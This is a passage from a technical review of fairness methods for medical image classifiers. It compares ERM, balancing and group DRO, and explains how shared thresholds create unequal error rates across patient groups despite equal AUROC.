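The ranking test that Zong and colleagues used to compare methods is not very sensitive. With eleven algorithms and 18 combinations, two algorithms' average ranks must differ by about 3.6 places for the difference to be significant. If ERM ranked sixth on average, another method would need an average rank of about 2.4 to do significantly better. A small, steady gain could easily fall below this threshold.

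If noise were hiding a small gain from a method, the method should still score above ERM more often than below it. On the two large chest X-ray collections, group DRO had a lower worst-group AUROC than ERM in five of six comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.024, and balancing was lower in all six. These comparisons share images, so they aren't independent, but they show no sign of a hidden gain. On a collection of 550 brain scans, group DRO lowered worst-group AUROC by 0.20 when patients were grouped by age band and raised it by 0.12 when they were grouped by sex. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the brain scan results are mostly noise.

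The precision of Zhang and colleagues' results varies just as widely. The table shows estimates of that precision based on their group sizes, assuming independent images, an AUROC of 0.85, and a correlation of 0.8 between models.

| Label and group | Positive test images | 95% interval for a difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding, aged 80 or over, MIMIC-CXR | 1,900 | ±0.007 |
| Fracture, Black patients, MIMIC-CXR | 73 | ±0.035 |
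| Fracture, Black patients, CheXpert | 49 | ±0.043 |

Suppose two models had the same measured AUROC. The first result would then rule out a gain of much more than 0.01, even with some allowance for repeated images, but the fracture results would not rule out a gain of 0.03.

Large test sets can show gains for the worst group when the gains are big enough. Lotfinia and colleagues compared networks pretrained on X-rays and their written reports with networks pretrained on X-rays alone. Adding the reports raised overall AUROC by a median of 0.043 and significantly raised the lowest AUROC among the race groups in 36 of 52 comparisons. If group DRO produced gains this large for common findings, the chest X-ray benchmarks would probably have shown them.

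For rare findings, a test set can be too small to detect even a gain that matters to patients. Suppose doctors care about finding five more of every 100 cases. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example with X-rays of bone fractures, in which detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% takes 438 patients assessed by both methods. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have a fracture, so detecting the same rise in sensitivity for a group would take about 438 patients with fractures from that group. MIMIC-CXR has only about 435 images of Black patients that are labeled with a fracture, and some may show the same patient, so even using all of them for testing would not be enough.

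## Does the difference lie in the model or in the shared decision threshold?

Lotfinia and colleagues found that most of the published gaps they checked in sensitivity and false positive rate were larger than chance would produce, but almost none of the gaps in AUROC were. These results are compatible because raising all of a group's scores by the same amount changes its error rates at a shared threshold but not its AUROC.

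### Equal ranking with unequal error rates

Suppose a model's raw scores in group A follow two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for images without pneumothorax and 1.5 for images with it. In group B, every score is 0.4 higher. The hospital calls an image positive if it scores above 1.

| | Group A, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1.4 |
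|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 27% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 82% | 69% |

In both groups, the score of a random positive case minus the score of a random negative case has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so it is Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856 in both groups, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

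At a threshold of 1, group B has more false positives but fewer missed cases, so neither group does worse on both kinds of error. Raising group B's threshold to 1.4 gives both groups the same error rates without retraining. Training the model to recognize the disease better in group B would not equalize them. If training raised only the scores of group B's positive images, by another 0.2, the group's AUROC would rise to 0.885, but its false positive rate would still be 27% and the sensitivity gap would grow from 12 to 17 points.

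Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a network trained on MIMIC-CXR, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. For "No Finding", the AUROC was 0.85 for both White and Black patients. At a shared threshold, however, the false positive rate was 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients, and sensitivity was 75% and 80%, respectively. A false positive for this label means the model classifies a sick patient as healthy.

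### A test on 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds more generally. They froze the parameters of 13 public *encoders*, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and fitted a logistic regression classifier to the features for each diagnosis. This produced 117 models for chest X-rays (nine encoders for each of 13 findings), eight for skin images and eight for retinal images. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Each model had one threshold for all groups, set so that it detected 80% of the positive validation images.

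Two of the chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race, and each comes from a single hospital. The table gives the difference between the race groups with the highest and lowest values.

| Race differences in 117 models | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median difference in AUROC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
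| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

Testing each hospital separately changed the results substantially. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the chest X-ray datasets, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC. But all of the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

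Race differences in sensitivity were not significant in either hospital, but groups with lower false positive rates also tended to have lower sensitivity, as in the shifted-score example. In MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. If scores were normally distributed as in the example, these rates would correspond to AUROCs of 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for White patients, and White patients' scores would be about half a standard deviation higher.

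Differences in age or X-ray view did not fully explain the result. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, in the same hospital and with the same X-ray view, the race difference in false positive rate was still significant in 88 of the 117 models.

They repeated the tests on another 299 models, using 22 encoders they had pretrained themselves and one with random parameters. Again, no model had a significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly in 259 models in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert. The median difference in false positive rate, averaged over the two hospitals, was 0.093 with the random encoder and 0.092 with the public ones. The gap therefore doesn't seem to depend on what the encoder learned in pretraining.

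### Exceptions and limits

The results for sex were similar to those for race, except in PadChest, a Spanish dataset, where AUROC differed significantly between men and women in 8 of 54 models. Seven of these models detected an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. In the other four datasets tested for sex differences, AUROC did not differ significantly in any model.

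For age, by contrast, AUROC differed significantly between age bands within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate differed significantly in 116. Setting a separate threshold for each age band could not remove the AUROC differences. Differences by type of health insurance looked similar at first, but the AUROC differences were no longer significant when the researchers compared patients of similar age.

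The race groups may still differ in AUROC by an amount that matters. Even before correction for multiple tests, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR and about 0.065 in CheXpert to be significant. Many of the gains that researchers hope for from group DRO are smaller than that. AUROC differences had to be similarly large to be significant in skin and retinal images, where no difference by race, ethnicity or skin type was significant in AUROC or error rates. The evidence for equal ranking with unequal error rates across races therefore comes from chest X-rays.

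Another limitation is that Lotfinia and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only the final classifier. The main benchmarks usually trained the whole network, which could learn features that work better for one group. Glocker and colleagues trained the whole network and found similar AUROCs across races, but they studied only two labels in detail. Two of the public encoders were pretrained on many of the test images, though leaving them out did not change the main result.

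### Training, model selection and decisions use different measures

If all groups have nearly the same AUROC, there is little difference between them for reweighting to correct. The lowest AUROC can still rise, but mainly through changes that help every group. This may explain some of the ties between group DRO and balancing when groups are defined by race or sex. It doesn't explain why group DRO also failed to help in Zhang and colleagues' comparison by age, where groups are more likely to differ in AUROC.

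A method can also reduce the errors that matter to patients without raising AUROC, or raise AUROC without reducing those errors. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which penalises inaccurate probabilities whether or not they affect a decision. Suppose doctors follow up every patient with a risk of at least 14%. Scoring a patient with a true risk of 2% at 6% does not change the decision, while scoring a patient with a true risk of 13% at 15% leads to an unnecessary follow-up. Yet the first mistake adds more than ten times as much to the expected loss. Group DRO uses the same loss to set its group weights. Researchers then often select models by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues selected models by worst-group AUROC, the equality constraints did not close the gaps in true and false positive rates.

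*Net benefit* measures the value of decisions at a particular threshold. For a risk threshold $t$ and a disease prevalence $\pi$, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi - \text{false positive rate} \times (1-\pi) \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a detected case. At a threshold of 14%, it is about one sixth, because a doctor who acts at that risk accepts about six false alarms for each case found.

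*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used this measure to compare training methods. The models predicted heart attacks and strokes from insurance records, to decide who should take statins. The researchers trained versions of group DRO on the log-loss and on AUROC. No method consistently gave more net benefit than ERM for every group, although the AUROC version of group DRO did slightly better in some cases. These gains disappeared once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for inaccurate probabilities. Group DRO had improved the probabilities near the threshold, and adjusting the thresholds gave ERM the same benefit without retraining. The study didn't use images, but researchers could run the same comparison on any of the imaging benchmarks.

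Another option is to train the model directly for the decision. Net benefit, like an error rate, has no useful gradient, so *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can optimise.

### Two studies that target errors at the threshold

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, add two penalties aimed at gaps in error rates. At each training step, the method compares all age, race and sex groups in the current batch to find the group whose positive images have the lowest average score and the group whose negative images have the highest. The first penalty applies if the lowest-scoring positives in the first group score below the highest-scoring negatives from any group. The second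 applies if the highest-scoring negatives in the second group score above the lowest-scoring positives from any group.

This penalty compares images across groups, unlike a group's AUROC. In the shifted-score example, a positive image from group A scores above a negative image from group B only 78% of the time, although the AUROC within each group is 0.856.

The researchers tested the method on 3,300 retinal maps for glaucoma and on 82,282 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each model applied a single threshold to all groups. The gap in the table is one minus the average of two ratios: the lowest group sensitivity divided by the highest, and the lowest group false positive rate divided by the highest. The gap is zero when all groups have equal rates, and it is 0.29 in the shifted-score example.

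| Method | Gap, retinal maps | Change in AUROC | Gap, MIMIC-CXR | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.354 | | 0.254 | |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

On MIMIC-CXR, group DRO reduced the gap by more than a third, yet a benchmark based on AUROC would have shown only a small loss. The new penalty did even better. However, the ratio between two groups' rates can improve without helping anyone. If the groups' false positive rates rose from 16% and 27% to 30% and 41%, the difference would stay at 11 points but the ratio would rise from 0.59 to 0.73. Kurian and colleagues report the ratios rather than the rates for each group. They also did not compare their method with ERM using group-specific thresholds, which would show whether the penalty achieves anything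 that changing the threshold cannot.

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* isolates the effect of the threshold by applying two threshold rules to the same scores, which come from a model trained with extra weight on rare findings in small groups. The first rule maximises the F1 score for each finding. For rare findings, the second rule finds as many cases as possible in the worst group while keeping at least 5% of positive calls correct.

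| | VinDr-CXR, first rule | VinDr-CXR, second rule | MIMIC-CXR, first rule | MIMIC-CXR, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare findings missed | 47.1% | 26.9% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Positive calls for rare findings per 100 studies | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the new thresholds reduced missed findings by 12.5 points. Under the first rule, the five training methods, including group DRO, differed by less than 4 points. The choice of threshold therefore mattered more than the choice of training method, though the new thresholds also tripled the number of positive calls. The results for VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, are much less certain because its test set has only 56 positive labels for rare findings.

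This study applied each threshold to all groups, so the result doesn't show that group-specific thresholds close gaps. The worst race group in MIMIC-CXR benefited less than patients overall. Its share of missed findings fell from 94.5% to 88.0%, but the gap between it and the overall figure grew from 8 to 14 points. The gaps for sex, age and insurance also grew.

Studies that set separate thresholds for different types of examination or patient provide more direct evidence. In results by Lotter that Lotfinia and colleagues re-examined, separate thresholds for different X-ray views reduced the gap in sensitivity between racial groups from 0.077 to 0.042, without using patients' race. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* reports that a commercial system with its default threshold detected 76.3% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in inpatients but only 46.8% in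 outpatients. Separate, lower thresholds raised these figures to 93.5% and 87.2%. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the best thresholds for three manufacturers' machines were 16, 30 and 37. Using them instead of a general threshold cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, with no significant change in the cancer detection rate.

### When should groups have different thresholds?

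Equalizing error rates can require doctors to treat patients with the same risk differently. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from diabetes screening, where patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. At that threshold, screening would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both figures 0.7%. But some white patients would then be screened unnecessarily, and some Asian patients would miss screening that would benefit them.

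Whether this objection applies depends on why the scores differ. In the shifted-score example, suppose 10% of group A have the disease and the scores are calibrated for that group. Group B's scores could be higher because the disease is more common there, at 17%, and the scores correctly reflect this. Or the disease could be equally common in both groups, and a different scanner could raise group B's scores for no medical reason. The table shows a patient's actual risk at each threshold.

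| Reason for the higher scores in group B | Group A, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| The scanner raises the scores | 14% | 8% | 14% |

If the disease is more common in group B, the shared threshold already treats patients with the same risk the same way. Raising group B's threshold would deny follow-up to patients with risks between 14% and 23% and lower net benefit by about five units per 1,000 patients, equivalent to detecting five fewer cases. If the scanner is responsible, the higher threshold corrects a real error. Pfohl and colleagues explain that one threshold is best for all groups if the model is calibrated for each group and each type of error is equally harmful in every group.

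AUROC, sensitivity and the false positive rate are identical in the two cases, so researchers can't use them to tell which one applies. They need to check calibration within each group, as *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) recommends for skin cancer models, and whether the groups differ in other ways. Glocker and colleagues resampled their MIMIC-CXR test set so that the race groups had similar ages and disease prevalence. For "No Finding", the false positive rate went from 19% to 20% for White patients and from 25% to 21% for Black patients. For pleural effusion, most of the difference remained. A race-specific threshold for "No Finding" could therefore be correcting mainly for the mix of patients at one hospital, and might be wrong at another.

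Group-specific thresholds also require a group label for each patient and enough positive images to set each threshold. With 20 positive validation images, the estimated sensitivity at a threshold meant to give 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Combining four age bands, three race groups and two sexes would require 24 thresholds, many based on very few cases.

There may still be a reason to use different risk thresholds for different groups when a hospital cannot follow up everyone who would benefit, and so has to set its threshold above the medically ideal one. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers this case. A threshold closer to the ideal for the most underserved group would raise that group's net benefit, but could reduce the total benefit across all patients.

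## When does minimising average error already minimise worst-group error?

ERM, balancing and group DRO differ only in how much weight they give each group. The weights matter when a model that is better for one group is worse for another. If one model is the best possible for every group, that model minimises all three objectives, and reweighting cannot lower the worst-group error.

### Models as points in a plane

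*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) summarises a model by its *risk profile*, which lists its error or average loss on each group. With two groups, A and B, each model is a point in a plane, with its error on A on the horizontal axis and its error on B on the vertical axis. Better models therefore lie further down and to the left.

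The models a method can choose from form a region in this plane. If two models have profiles (0.10, 0.40) and (0.30, 0.20), choosing between them by coin toss for each patient gives (0.20, 0.30), the point halfway between them. A region that includes all such mixtures is convex, meaning it has no dents.

A weighted average of the two errors is constant along a straight line, and minimising it means sliding that line down and to the left until it just touches the region. When 90% of the data come from group A, ERM's line is steep, because a one-point fall in A's error offsets a nine-point rise in B's. Balancing uses a line at 45 degrees. Group DRO minimises the worst-group error. The points where that error is below a given value form a square with one corner at zero, and minimising it means shrinking the square until it just touches the region.

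These shapes usually touch the region at different points. They can all touch the same point if the region has a bottom-left corner, which is a model with the lowest possible error on both groups. Suppose the irreducible errors are 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, and one model achieves both. Then for any positive weights,

$$w_A e_A + w_B e_B \ge 0.10\,w_A + 0.20\,w_B,$$

and only the profile (0.10, 0.20) makes the two sides equal. The worst-group error can't fall below 0.20 either, since B's error alone is at least that high. Giving B 99% of the weight would not change this.

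Group DRO can still do worse than ERM for group A here. A model at (0.15, 0.20) has the same worst-group error as the corner, so group DRO can return either model, even though the first has a higher error on A and no lower error on B.

### Why one model can be best for every group

Let $p_A(x)$ be the probability that a patient in group A with image $x$ has the disease, and let $f_A(x)$ be how common that image is in group A. Define $p_B$ and $f_B$ in the same way. Martinez and colleagues derive the score that minimises a weighted average of the two groups' losses:

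$$h(x) = \frac{w_A f_A(x)\,p_A(x) + w_B f_B(x)\,p_B(x)}{w_A f_A(x) + w_B f_B(x)}$$

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model class that contains every possible function, so the best score can be found for each image separately. Under cross-entropy or squared loss, this score is the weighted share of positives among patients with that image, which the formula calculates.

In general, $h(x)$ is a compromise between $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$, and the weights determine where it falls. Two conditions make a compromise unnecessary:

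- **The label depends on the image in the same way in both groups.** Then $p_A(x) = p_B(x)$, the weights cancel, and $h(x)$ equals that shared probability.
- **The image reveals the group.** Then each image occurs in only one group, so either $f_A(x)$ or $f_B(x)$ is zero, and $h(x)$ is the correct probability for the patient's own group.

In both cases, every patient gets the best possible score for their group. No model can have a lower loss on A or on B, so no model can have a lower worst-group loss. The same holds for error rates if the model labels an image positive when the predicted probability is above 0.5.

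Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove the same result geometrically. If the image reveals the group, a model can treat group A's images and group B's images independently. The region of achievable error pairs is then a rectangle, and its bottom-left corner gives both groups their lowest error.

The condition that the label depends on the image in the same way in both groups can hold even when the disease is more common in one group and that group's images are harder to classify. Suppose every X-ray looks either clear or suspicious. In both groups, 5% of patients with clear images and 70% of patients with suspicious ones have the disease, but 20% of images are suspicious in group A, compared with 60% in group B. The table shows the errors of three rules when 90% of the data comes from group A.

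| Rule | Error on A | Error on B | ERM's average | Balanced average | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call suspicious images positive | **0.10** | **0.20** | **0.11** | **0.15** | **0.20** |
| Call every image negative | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Call every image positive | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The disease is more than twice as common in group B as in group A, and B's lowest possible error is twice A's. The same rule still gives the lowest value in every column.

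The conditions don't have to hold exactly. Martinez and colleagues show that as the group becomes easier to predict from the image, a single model can come closer to the lowest achievable loss for every group at once. How easily the group can be predicted from a medical image depends on the attribute.

### When the groups compete

Now suppose, for simplicity, that every X-ray shows the same shadow, which indicates active disease in 30% of group A and 70% of group B, and that nothing in the image reveals the group. The model has to give all patients the same score, and the group weights used in training determine which group it misclassifies more often.

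| Weights on A and B | Score | Decision | Errors on A and B | Losses on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.34 | Negative | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.61, 0.88 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | Coin toss | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.66 | Positive | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.88, 0.61 |

Here group DRO lowers the worst-group error from 0.70 to 0.50 by raising A's error from 0.30 to 0.50. Balancing gives the same result because the example is symmetric. *MixMax* (2024) proves more generally that, if the model can be any bounded function, group DRO is equivalent to ordinary training on the group mixture whose lowest achievable loss is highest. In this example, that is the equal mixture.

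A model that knew each patient's group would have an error of 0.30 on both groups. Reweighting can't achieve this, because the image doesn't show which group the patient belongs to. Tian and colleagues' radiotherapy experiment with tumour stages may be a real example.

In practice, the best decision would probably differ between the groups for only some of the images. If 10% of each group's images showed the ambiguous shadow and the model already made the best decision for both groups on the rest, changing the decision on the shadows would lower B's error by only 0.04 and raise A's by the same amount.

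Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove that giving the majority more weight never shrinks the gap, defined as the minority's loss minus the majority's loss. Their proof compares the best model at a low majority weight with the best model at a high one. Each model has the lowest weighted loss at its own weight, so raising the weight must favour the second model at least as much as the first. Raising the weight favours models with larger gaps, so the second model's gap must be at least as large as the first's. When one model is best for both groups, the gap stays the same at every weight.

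Even when the groups compete, group DRO doesn't always equalise their errors. Suppose the best model for A has an error of 0.10 on A and 0.30 on B, and the best model for B has an error of 0.15 on A and 0.25 on B. Group B has the higher error even with its best model, so group DRO minimises B's error and leaves a gap of 0.10. Liang and colleagues call such inputs *group-skewed*, and expect them when the data are more accurate for one group than for the other.

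#### Groups that include the label

Reducing one group's error is much more likely to increase another's if the groups are defined partly by the label. Suppose the groups in the example with clear and suspicious images were patients with and without the disease. Calling fewer images positive would reduce errors for patients without the disease and increase them for patients with it. One model can be best for both groups only if the image is enough to determine the diagnosis.

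Martinez and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Worst-group accuracy was 19.0% with ERM, 66.8% with balancing and 72.6% with their worst-group method. However, their method reduced overall accuracy to 76.2%, from 89.5% with ERM. When they predicted income with groups defined only by gender, a linear model's accuracy on the worse group barely changed, from 80.5% to 81.0%.

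They also used skin images from HAM10000. They found no significant differences by age or race with ERM, so they treated each diagnosis as a group. Compared with balancing, their method then lowered the squared loss on the worst diagnosis from 0.64 to 0.56 but raised the average over all images from 0.41 to 0.49.

### Models that are too simple

The proof also fails if the model class doesn't contain the best model. Suppose half of each group has the disease, and group A's scores have a mean of 0 without the disease and 1.5 with it, and a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scanner raises every score by 1.5 and leaves a visible mark on the image. The image therefore reveals the group, but the classifier can only apply one cut-off to both groups' scores.

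| Cut-off | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (ERM, with 90% of the data from A) | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 (balancing and group DRO) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 for A and 2.25 for B | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Within this class, reweighting improves performance for group B but worsens it for group A. A larger model that detected the mark could subtract 1.5 from B's scores and do at least as well for both groups.

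Large networks are flexible enough to learn a correction like this, though training may not find it. A linear classifier on frozen features is more limited and can fail to correct for the scanner even if the features contain all the necessary information.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

When lowering one group's loss raises another's, Martinez and colleagues propose choosing the Pareto-optimal model with the lowest worst-group loss, which they call *minimax Pareto fair*. Unlike plain worst-group training, this rule never selects a model with group losses of (0.15, 0.20) over one with (0.10, 0.20), because the first is not Pareto optimal.

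Their algorithm searches for group weights that lead to this model:

1. Train a model with the current weights and measure each group's loss.
2. Find the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss so far.
3. Shift some weight towards those groups and train again.
4. Keep the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

If one model is best for every group, reweighting the groups does not change which model is best. The algorithm can improve on ERM only if no single model is best for every group or if ERM has not found the best model.

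Searching over weights can also miss the model with the lowest worst-group error. Suppose only three models are available, with profiles (0.1, 0.8), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO would choose the third. But for any weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of 0.45 or less, while the third has 0.6, so minimising a weighted average never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a toy example with the same property. The problem disappears if the region is convex. For instance, tossing a coin between the first two models gives (0.45, 0.45), which is better for both groups than (0.6, 0.6).

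Martinez and colleagues argue that deep networks are close to convex in this sense, because a large enough network can approximate the average of two other networks' outputs. Even if such a network exists, gradient descent may not find it.

### Can another method be better for every group?

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any model whose group losses differ from ERM's must be worse for at least one group. If it were worse for none, it would be better for at least one, so its average loss would be lower than ERM's, which is impossible if ERM has found the minimum. The proof assumes that ERM minimises the average loss over the whole population and that every group makes up a positive share of that population.

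This result doesn't imply that ERM is best for the worst group. In the example with the ambiguous shadow, ERM meets all the assumptions and still has an error of 0.70 on group B. The same paper also considers group DRO when one group is missing from its list. It proves that, for at least one choice of the missing group, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution is worse than ERM for the missing one. This proposition doesn't give a condition under which ERM and group DRO coincide, so it can't explain why they often tie in benchmarks. The conditions that Martinez and colleagues and Liang and colleagues derive are more useful for this.

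The result about ERM does help to interpret improvements, though. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, some methods raised AUROC for both groups, as group DRO did on Fitzpatrick17k. AUROC is not the training loss, but such gains suggest that ERM had not reached the best average loss on new patients, and they can occur without any competition between groups.

### How much does limited data matter?

With limited data, a model can come close to the best average error and still be far from the best error on a small group. Suppose the lowest achievable errors are 0.10 on group A and 0.20 on group B, which makes up 10% of the population. A model with errors of 0.10 on A and 0.30 on B has an average error of 0.12, only 0.01 above the minimum, but its error on B is 0.10 above the minimum. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the general rule for its learning guarantees,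 which is that a bound of $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon/\gamma$ for a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population.

Even when one model is best for every group, ERM may not find it. In Waterbirds, each photograph shows both the bird and the background, so one model could in principle classify every group almost perfectly. ERM would find that model with unlimited data and perfect training. Yet in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, retraining the last layer on balanced data clearly helped the worst group.

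### Comparing the shared model with separate models

Researchers can test whether the groups compete by training a separate model for each group and comparing it with the shared one. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) defines the *benefit of splitting* as the worst-group loss of the best shared model minus that of the best separate models. Loss here is the average distance between a model's score and the true probability. In the example with the ambiguous shadow, the best shared score is 0.5, which is 0.2 away from both true probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7. Separate models would give the correct probabilities, so the benefit is 0.2. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the benefit is zero if the label depends on the image in the same way in both groups, or if the groups have no images in common.

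With real data, each separate model has fewer examples to learn from, and Wang and colleagues warn that splitting can harm the smaller group through overfitting. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) examines a related method for groups that can overlap, such as women and patients over 80. The method divides the data into regions whose members all belong to the same groups, then chooses the best model for each region. In the worst case, this multiplies the excess error by the square root of the number of groups, even with only two candidate models.

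A fairer comparison would start from the shared model and fine-tune a copy on each group. Researchers could also give one network the group label as an extra input, which lets it treat groups differently while still learning from all the data. They should compare losses as well as AUROC, using new patients and the same model selection rule. The result for the worst group could then be one of three:

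- **The separate model is about as good.** Changing the group weights is unlikely to help much, provided that the separate model had enough data and the comparison is precise.
- **The separate model is better.** The groups may compete, or the shared model may be too simple or poorly trained. If a larger or better-trained shared model closes the difference without the group label, competition was not the cause.
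- **The separate model is worse.** It probably had too little data, so the test can't rule out competition.

A second check is to train the shared model with several different group weights. If the groups compete, the resulting risk profiles should trace a curve, with one group improving as the other gets worse. If one model is best for both groups, the profiles should cluster around a single point. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops statistical methods for estimating such curves.

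Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each group in their chest X-ray benchmark, and balancing sometimes outperformed these models. This provides no evidence that groups defined by age, sex or race compete strongly with each other. However, the models for small groups, such as the oldest patients, may have had too little data to show such competition.

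## What if the worst group has harder images or worse labels?

Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, which helps only if training can lower that loss. Training may be unable to lower it if the group's images contain too little information about the disease, or if many of the group's labels are wrong.

### Three parts of a group's error

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into three parts. *Irreducible error* is the error that even the best possible model would make. The other two parts depend on the predictions the same network would make for each image if it were trained many times, each time on a new random sample of patients. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is the error due to the distance between the average of these predictions and the best possible prediction. *Variance* is the error due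 to the scatter of the individual predictions around their average.

$$\text{expected error}_g = \text{irreducible error}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Suppose 70% of the patients whose X-rays show a certain shadow have pneumothorax. The best score for these X-rays is 0.7, and its average squared loss of 0.21 is the irreducible error. If the network gives them 0.5 after training on one sample and 0.7 after training on another, the average score is 0.6. The bias is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, the variance is also 0.01, and the expected loss is 0.23. Error rates can be split in a similar way, but variance lowers the error on images where most of the networks disagree with the best model. The irreducible error is also multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the networks disagree with the best model more often, because a prediction that differs from the best one is sometimes right by luck.

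| Part | Common causes | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | The image lacks information | A better image, another type of scan, clinical data |
| Bias | A model that is too simple, training that favours another group, systematic label errors | A more flexible model, different group weights, corrected labels |
| Variance | Too few examples, random label errors | More examples, averaging several networks |

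Reweighting can change a group's bias and variance but not its irreducible error. Chen and colleagues also prove that if irreducible error differs between groups, a model can equalise their expected errors only by using extra information or by doing worse than the best possible model. Variance can also differ between groups of equal size. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same inaccuracy in a shared model can raise one group's loss more than another's because the groups' inputs differ.

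In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) give medical reasons why irreducible error differs between groups. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs on a chest X-ray, and older patients more often have several diseases at once. They cite a study by Larrazabal and colleagues in which classifiers for pneumothorax and pleural thickening did worse on women than on men even after training only on women. Under-representation can't explain that gap, but because the training set was limited, it's unclear how much of the gap is irreducible.

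### When group DRO picks the wrong group

Suppose a model has an error of 0.20 on group A, where the irreducible error is 0.10, and an error of 0.26 on group B, where the irreducible error is 0.25. For simplicity, let the losses equal the errors. Group DRO moves weight to group B because its loss is higher. With a step size of 0.1, each pair of draws, one from each group, multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by exp(0.1 × 0.06) = 1.006. If the weights start equal and the losses stay the same, group B has 95% of the weight after 500 pairs.

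Shifting weight to group B can prevent at most 10 mistakes per 1,000 patients in that group, while the best possible model would prevent 100 per 1,000 in group A. The weights would not start to move back until A's error exceeded B's, so A's error could rise from 0.20 to 0.25 without correction. If one model is best for both groups, unlimited data and perfect training would produce it regardless of the weights. With limited data, the low weight on group A can prevent the larger improvement in that group.

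Worst-group error is also a poor measure of progress in this situation. If a method lowered A's error all the way to 0.10, the worst-group error would still be 0.26, and a benchmark using it would show no gain.

### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on that group. The result is the *regret*:

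$$\text{Regret}_g(h) = L_g(h) - \min_{h'} L_g(h')$$

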